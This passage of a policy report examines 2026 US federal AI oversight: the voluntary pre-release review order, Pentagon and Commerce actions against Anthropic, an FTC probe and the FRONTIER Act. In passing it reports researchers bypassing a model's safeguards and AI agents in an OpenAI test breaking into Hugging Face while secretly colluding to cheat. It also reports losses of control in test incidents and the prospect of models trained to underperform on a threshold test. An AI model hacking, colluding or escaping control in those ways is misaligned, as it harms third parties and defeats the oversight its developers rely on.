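It is less certain whether Sacks's objection caused the cancellation. Trump's public explanation resembled what Sacks had told him about China, and the timing fits. But Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes one source as saying the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation," so he may already have been inclined to agree with Sacks. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a more mundane explanation from Politico, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

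The evidence that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped stop the order is the weakest. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop it, with help from sympathetic officials in the vice president's office and on Hassett's council. Axios' sources said all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the claim false, writing that he still did not know what the order contained and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump after that decision.

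One detail in the Post's account supports these denials. A source said that Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls with Trump took place on Thursday afternoon, after he had announced the postponement, and that he then told his staff the order could not go forward. If that is right, the calls may have made Trump firmer in his decision but did not prompt it.

AI companies did not all take the same position. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). Officials began sharing details with companies before the signing, according to *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026), so companies had a chance to object to particular terms. Pigman cites reports by The Information and other outlets that technology companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. That cut would have made the review much less useful,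 and companies could seek it without opposing the review itself.

### What changed before Trump signed

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to sources quoted in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it with no executives present on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Gizmodo had published the leaked draft in full, and the Federal Register published the signed text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

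| Provision | Leaked May draft | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Who designates a "covered frontier model" | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Same |
| How agencies assess models | A classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" | Same |
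| Trusted partners | Developers and the government select them together | Same |
| Compulsory approval | No "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" | Same wording |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

The rest of the text is the same apart from minor edits. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also describes the two versions as nearly identical. The leaked draft is very likely genuine, because the Post viewed a draft with the same 90-day window and sentence on licensing.

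The shorter window is therefore well documented, but the explanation for it comes from anonymous sources. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites one who said that Sacks had secured both the 30-day limit and the voluntary form while others pushed for a mandatory review. The claim about the limit fits the Post's report that he had already asked for a shorter window. The claim about the voluntary form is harder to interpret because the May draft was voluntary too. Sacks may have won that argument before the draft leaked, or he may have defeated a new push for mandatory review after the cancellation.

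After the signing, Sacks praised the order and rejected fears that it would lead to an "FDA for AI." He wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the draft he had reportedly urged Trump not to sign contained the same ban, so the ban cannot explain why he changed his position, though the shorter window might.

Trump also gave up less with the ban than it seems. Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. He could perhaps have revived Biden's requirement that developers report test results, which rested on the Defense Production Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled."

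### How the review is meant to work

The order describes a sequence that a developer can enter or leave as it likes:

1. While a model is still in development, its developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking abilities with the classified test. The NSA director decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Pentagon officials.
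3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

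Under the text, the 30 days run up to a model's release to the trusted partners, though many news reports said they ran up to its public release. The public may get the model later, depending on how long the partners have exclusive access.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming, and it gives officials no power to delay a release or require a fix. It also uses only hacking ability to determine which models are covered, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or resist human control, could be left out. The White House stressed the review's narrow scope on the day of the signing, posting, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

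The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the NSA, an intelligence agency, now decides which commercial models need attention, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on them. Foreign developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that leaving so much to the NSA director set a "dangerous precedent," since an administration could use the designation against a company it was fighting. He cited Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

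Companies could still have good reasons to join. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that those that join early might help shape the network of trusted partners and build credibility with the security agencies.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn this outline into a working framework. A White House official said the agencies met the deadline and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller firms, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

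The framework's contents mostly have to be inferred. The order called for terms of access, protections for companies' secrets, and a way to choose trusted partners. Semafor reported beforehand that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations the government was already running. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that open-source models came up at the briefing, but its sources did not describe any decisions.

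The order makes the hacking test classified, and Axios reports that the threshold for a covered model is classified too. The order does not classify the framework, but the White House chose not to publish it. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

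There are sound reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train a model to score below the threshold. The reasons for hiding how long a review lasts, who can be a trusted partner, or how the government protects a company's model are much less clear. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Even allied governments did not know whether they would qualify for early access, or whether a developer in the program could still give them a model to test themselves.

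Secrecy also favors the companies invited to preview the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left out open-source developers. A company that was not invited would have to decide whether to join the program without having read its terms.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. If so, the gap in the center's publications that Congress asked about in August was deliberate.

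### Who took part, and which releases waited

The government has published no list of participants. OpenAI and Google have both given it models before release, and Google said on 21 July that 3.5 Flash Cyber was one of them. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly pressed Meta to join in June, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models. Meta attended the August briefing, which did not commit it to anything. Anthropic worked with officials on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, but only after the Commerce Department had put export controls on both models.

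The limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a delay at the government's request. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June but waited until 9 July, and in the meantime it told the government which partners had access. OpenAI said publicly at the time that the government had asked for the preview.

Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. Tom's Hardware reports, citing unnamed sources, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Sam Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. The White House later said that OpenAI needed no permission. Altman wrote in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long-term model."

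Officials seeking the delay asked for more caution than OpenAI's safety policy required, based on criteria they had not published. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it tested, had not crossed the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Fortune (2026). The delay did not come from the new framework either, which was still unfinished, as Quartz (2026) noted.

OpenAI slowed work on its next major model, Astra, on its own initiative. In August it said it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, so its own policy required stronger safeguards before development continued at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company informed the administration voluntarily. The government then reviewed Astra under the voluntary process. Axios' *Altman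 raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called the review "productive" in a public interview with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 2 September. His praise is weak evidence that the process works well, because he was speaking to the secretary while OpenAI was waiting to release a model.

### Is it still voluntary?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the program is voluntary in name only. Trump promised on 2 June not to require licenses. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models, and two weeks after that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked. No single step created a licensing system, Conner says, but together they amount to one because every developer now knows what the government can do to a company that displeases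 it. He worries that a president could secretly delay one company's model while clearing a rival's.

People with very different politics share part of this concern. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called voluntarism a "continuing fiction" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

A voluntary program can also become compulsory in practice without threats. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join, courts and customers may come to treat the review as part of ordinary care. A company that skipped it would then be in a worse position if its model caused harm.

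The claim that licensing now exists in law is weak, because a developer can still refuse review and the order contains no penalty. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block any attempt to turn the review into a permit system without a statute. These legal protections are less help to a company with a model ready to sell, since a lawsuit could easily take longer than the delay. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, made the opposite complaint, that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans."

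Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a voluntary program can become a template for a mandatory one, and that a long review is a real disadvantage in a fast race. They still defended the May draft, arguing that officials who worry about a model will seek access to it whether or not a procedure exists. Without a procedure, they argued, the government would deal with each company through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case.

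The GPT-5.6 episode supports them more than it supports Sacks. He had warned that companies would end up waiting for approval, and within a month of the signing OpenAI was doing roughly that. But abandoning the order in May would not have removed either source of pressure, because the export controls rested on older law and Lutnick could have called Altman without any order.

A clear procedure could have protected OpenAI by limiting what officials could ask for and how long they could take. Order 14409 sets only weak limits because its final section gives companies no right to enforce it in court. A developer could not use the order to sue over a review that ran past 30 days. Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. The government would have to disclose its decisions under that power, and companies could challenge them in court.

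## Federal action against single companies under existing law

On 14 September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for new AI rules, posting, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also said his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things but did not elaborate. The Associated Press reported that he meant Anthropic in particular.

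By then the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and the Commerce Department had forced two of its models offline. The FTC was also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pentagon and Commerce actions show that officials can seriously damage a company under existing law, but they are much weaker evidence that existing law makes frontier AI safe.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed them to use it for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

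The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

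Amodei refused on 26 February. He had argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

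The Pentagon based the designations on two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which let it exclude suppliers over risks such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, and the courts have reached conflicting results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company's speech, denied it a fair process, and misused § 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei and who now sits on the Super Intelligence Force. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized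 it in the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could impose the wider punishment.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September in the § 4713 case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court also found no constitutional violation, so the different statutes explain only part of the conflict between the rulings.

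On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026)), which was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

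A win might come too late to matter much commercially. As of September, the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

This is a poor example of a guardrail because the government was trying to remove two safety limits and punished the company for keeping them. People can still reasonably disagree about whether a company or an elected government should decide how the military uses AI.

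### The Commerce Department's export letter

The second case did start with a safety concern. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newly released model, and used it to find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world.

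The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no quick way to check its customers' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's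 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The government has not published the evidence that would settle the disagreement.

The legal basis was also shaky. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. He cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a rule meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners from everywhere, although the rule applies only to specific countries.

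It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or code. The department might answer that access lets foreign companies copy a model through distillation, which Anthropic itself has warned about. The essay calls this argument weak because the rules don't treat possible access to a technology as a release of it.

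Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, letting approved organizations use Mythos 5, and withdrew the rest on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. After its own tests, CAISI agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." Commerce can bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change." Spencer Fane notes that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

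Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the restrictions on 23 June. The withdrawal a week later probably made it less likely that a court will ever decide whether the letter was legal.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC has the broadest authority of the three, because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices by almost any company. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

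The FTC began its investigation in the summer and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over their recent safety incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) made the subpoenas public on 15 October. They sought records on the incidents and on the companies' safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

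The commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its planned stock offering to investors. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received such demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. At that point the commission was still gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law.

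The FTC can use a subpoena to make a company hand over information, but to make it change a model, the agency has to win a case or reach a settlement. Its settlements in privacy and data security cases often last 20 years and require outside audits, so similar settlements could come fairly close to safety oversight of one or two developers.

However, consumer law does not fit the Hugging Face break-in well, because the victim was another company and the harm came from a test rather than a product that OpenAI had sold. The commission might more easily show that a developer misdescribed its safety practices, as California alleges in its own suit against OpenAI. But, as with SB 53, a developer can reduce the risk of such a claim by making few promises about safety.

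### How these powers compare with a safety statute

Congress passed the laws behind all three actions, but it did not write any of them to set safety standards for AI. Here is how they compare with a statute that did:

| | Applies to all developers alike? | Acts before harm? | Public standard? | Can courts review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklisting | No, the Pentagon picks a supplier | Yes, but only for risks to government systems | The law is public but broad | Yes, though judges defer on national security |
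| Commerce letter | No, it binds the company that receives it | Yes | No published threshold for models | Only to a limited extent |
| FTC investigation | The law does, but the FTC chooses its targets | Usually after an incident | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Frontier safety statute | Yes, above a set threshold | It can, for example by requiring tests before release | Yes, though some tests may be classified | Normally yes |

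The Commerce letter is the hardest to challenge because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Whether a statute would be fairer depends partly on how Congress writes it. A vague one could let officials choose their targets, and prosecutors and regulators always have some discretion. But Congress could also require officials to publish their criteria, explain their decisions and give companies a chance to respond. On 10 June, two days before the Commerce letter, Amodei asked for a law with protections of this kind that would let the government block dangerous releases.

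Trump is right that these powers are strong. No state law on frontier AI could have taken a model used by hundreds of millions of people offline in an evening. But none of the three powers required OpenAI to isolate its agents properly before July's tests or to tell the government about the tests. The federal government can punish a developer once it has concerns, but it has no reliable way to find out which developers it should be concerned about.

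Intent requirements limit the government's power to bring criminal charges. Export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, but only if they are willful. The main federal hacking law also generally requires intent, which would be difficult to prove if AI agents broke into a company without instructions to do so. None of these three cases has led to a criminal charge.

### Flexibility or favoritism

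The administration's best argument is speed, since a model can acquire a dangerous ability long before Congress or an agency writes a rule about it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to. He also said that more regulation does not equal more national security, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter led to better safeguards within three weeks, though the company might have agreed to them without the threat of prosecution.

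Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That is a good reason for the military to buy from another company, but it does not explain why a contractor should have been barred from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

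Critics in Congress come from both parties. Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from two Democrats and two Republicans, including Obernolte, asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. In industry, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the Pentagon ruling creates more uncertainty for contractors.

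The evidence of retaliation varies by case. It is strong for the Pentagon's actions because a judge found retaliation after examining the government's records, although the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in the parallel case.

The evidence about the motive for the Commerce letter is circumstantial. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Other developers' models could reportedly reproduce the results that alarmed officials, yet no similar order against another developer has become public. However, Fable 5 was new and unusually capable, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month.

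Favoritism toward a rival is even harder to show. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm this, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI but is also a major investor in it, so it would not clearly have benefited from a shutdown.

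There is little public evidence that the FTC is retaliating against Anthropic. The demand for testimony came at a difficult time for the company, but the investigation also covers OpenAI and began before Amodei's September essay. The incidents would have given any consumer regulator a reason to ask questions.

### What companies do under this pressure

In the Pentagon case, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Lin's order lists chilled speech among the effects of the government's actions.

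Even so, the pressure has not silenced the industry. Amodei criticized federal policy repeatedly after the blacklisting, and Altman joined him in September. TechNet and other trade groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. The employees signed "in their personal capacities," so their brief does not show where their employers stood. Companies with large legal budgets can also speak out at less risk than a small contractor that depends on the Pentagon. Some of those contractors may have kept quiet, but they would have little reason to say so.

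There is better evidence that government pressure leads companies to make commitments. Anthropic made its June promises while the government was restricting its most advanced models. Kessler then told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June order. He was using the threat of export controls to get companies to participate.

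The same threat may have helped to produce the White House Accord in September, but this is conjecture. Anthropic signed it four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, but Amodei had already called for outside scrutiny of AI companies, and most of the other signatories had not faced any comparable action. A company might sign because it believes in audits, because it fears a letter like Lutnick's, or for both reasons, and its motive cannot be inferred from its signature alone.

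## What the bills in Congress would require

A statute could replace private orders like Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic with rules that every developer can read in advance. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have made the most detailed attempt to write one. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before formal introduction. On 23 July they introduced a reworked version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a further update and, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, promised the full text later.

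### From the June draft to the July bill

The June draft filled 269 pages and also dealt with schools, job losses and fraud. The July bill has 74 pages and covers only frontier models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the line that Biden drew in 2023 and California kept. They differ on much else, as a comparison of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows:

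| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before | Trained a frontier model |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Very large developer | No such tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
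| Audits | A licensed private auditor checks whether a developer obeys the rules and whether its safeguards are adequate | Any qualified outsider checks whether a large developer follows its framework; a licensed auditor judges whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate |
| Reportable incidents | Theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, failure of a safeguard | Theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception of the developer |
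| Emergency orders | No section on them | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | None |
| Main regulator | Director of CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State laws | Three-year bar on laws aimed at developing models | Bar without an end date, limited to three subjects |

In one of the smaller changes in the table, the July bill dropped failures of a model's safeguards from what companies would have to report, perhaps because that category could have covered every trick that gets a chatbot to break its rules. Under the June draft, Anthropic would probably have had to report such a failure when Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on its Fable 5 within days of the draft's release. The July bill went further than the June draft in one respect, by adding help with cyber weapons to the definition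 of catastrophic risk.

The most disputed provision was the three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models," a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper notes. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted by Roll Call complained instead that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

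The July bill would bar state laws on only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for children and their own purchasing rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* attributes the narrower preemption and the sharper rules on audits and reporting to seven weeks of feedback. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, similarly credited researchers, experts and civil society groups in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The text did move toward the critics on these points, though sponsors also like to show that they listened.

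It also moved away from them on preemption by dropping the three-year limit. The three remaining subjects are the ones the state frontier laws cover, and the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*). The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but "new" is ambiguous. A court might read it to mean any duty that federal law lacks, or only duties that states create after the bill becomes law. Under the second reading, the three targeted laws could survive.

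The consumer group Public Knowledge called the July bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also saw progress but still objected to the preemption. Trahan's November update largely meets that objection, since she now wants a federal floor that states can exceed.

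Nobody has given a clear public reason for dropping the whistleblower protections. They were among several provisions that the June draft took from earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes them as the draft's best-thought-out section. The July bill creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, can report a safety incident, so ARI's complaint that whistleblowers have no way to report violations is slightly too strong. But the channel doesn't cover other breaches of the law, and the bill would do nothing for an employee whom a company fired for using it.

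The change of regulator is also hard to explain. The June draft would have put CAISI into law and given its director most of the new responsibilities. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July bill never mentions CAISI. The bill instead creates an under secretary, whom the commerce secretary appoints without a Senate vote. The only funding it authorizes for the job is fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The under secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license auditors, and read every incident report.

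### What developers would have to do

The July bill would require even the smallest frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions, and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework. The developer could publish it on the day of release, so the government would have no guaranteed time to examine the model before release.

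Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, how it uses those findings to decide whether to release the model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. Once a year it must hire an outsider to check whether it followed the framework. It must report on catastrophic risks from the models it uses internally every three months, unless it agrees on another schedule with the under secretary. It must also register each year and disclose its major owners.

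Very large developers do all this and must also hire an independent verification organization, or IVO, which is a private auditor with a government license. The IVO judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which is a different question from whether the company kept its promises. The process has four steps:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, with any fixes it recommends.
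2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes the report, with sensitive passages removed.

The bill does not directly require the developer to carry out the recommended fixes. The under secretary could require them by rule, because the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a rule, a developer could complete all four steps on time, ignore the fixes and face no penalty, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

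Most breaches carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. The US attorney general can sue to collect it, and so can state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case has to wait. An administration that wanted to protect a company could keep a state from getting to trial by filing its own case and pursuing it slowly.

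The duties would also take effect late. If an identical bill became law on 1 March 2027, the under secretary's rules would be due by 28 August, and developers would have to publish their first frameworks by March 2028. They would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the under secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for issuing a license, so the under secretary could postpone the hiring requirement indefinitely by approving no one.

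### The July break-in under the FRONTIER Act

In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, linked the bill to the Hugging Face break-in. If the law had been fully in force and OpenAI's agents had run on a model above the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI's revenue and spending would almost certainly have made it a very large developer.

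The incident would probably be reportable under the FRONTIER Act. California's law generally requires an injury before a loss of control becomes reportable, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The bill lists "loss of control" without defining it, though, so companies could dispute whether an incident qualifies. OpenAI might say that it could have shut the agents down at any moment. Anthropic, whose models also hacked companies during tests, blamed its evaluation setup. According to CFO Dive, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet in one case if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the test. A company could similarly claim that its model misunderstood instructions and never escaped control.

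The category for deception might also apply, since the agents secretly worked together to cheat. That category exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skills. The government would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

**When would reports be due?** OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July, so its report would have been due by 24 July at the latest. If it worked out what had happened on 18 July, the deadline would have been 21 July. Because the 72 hours start only when the company knows enough, a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. A separate 24-hour deadline for telling law enforcement applies only if someone is in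 imminent danger of death or serious injury, and nothing public suggests that anyone was.

The report would have gone to the under secretary and to the state attorneys general who had signed up. The bill doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, so Hugging Face might not have learned of the incident any sooner than it did. The public would get only anonymized totals, once a year. The report would mainly have helped the officials who had to decide what to do next. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 test incidents, many of those incidents might also have required reports.

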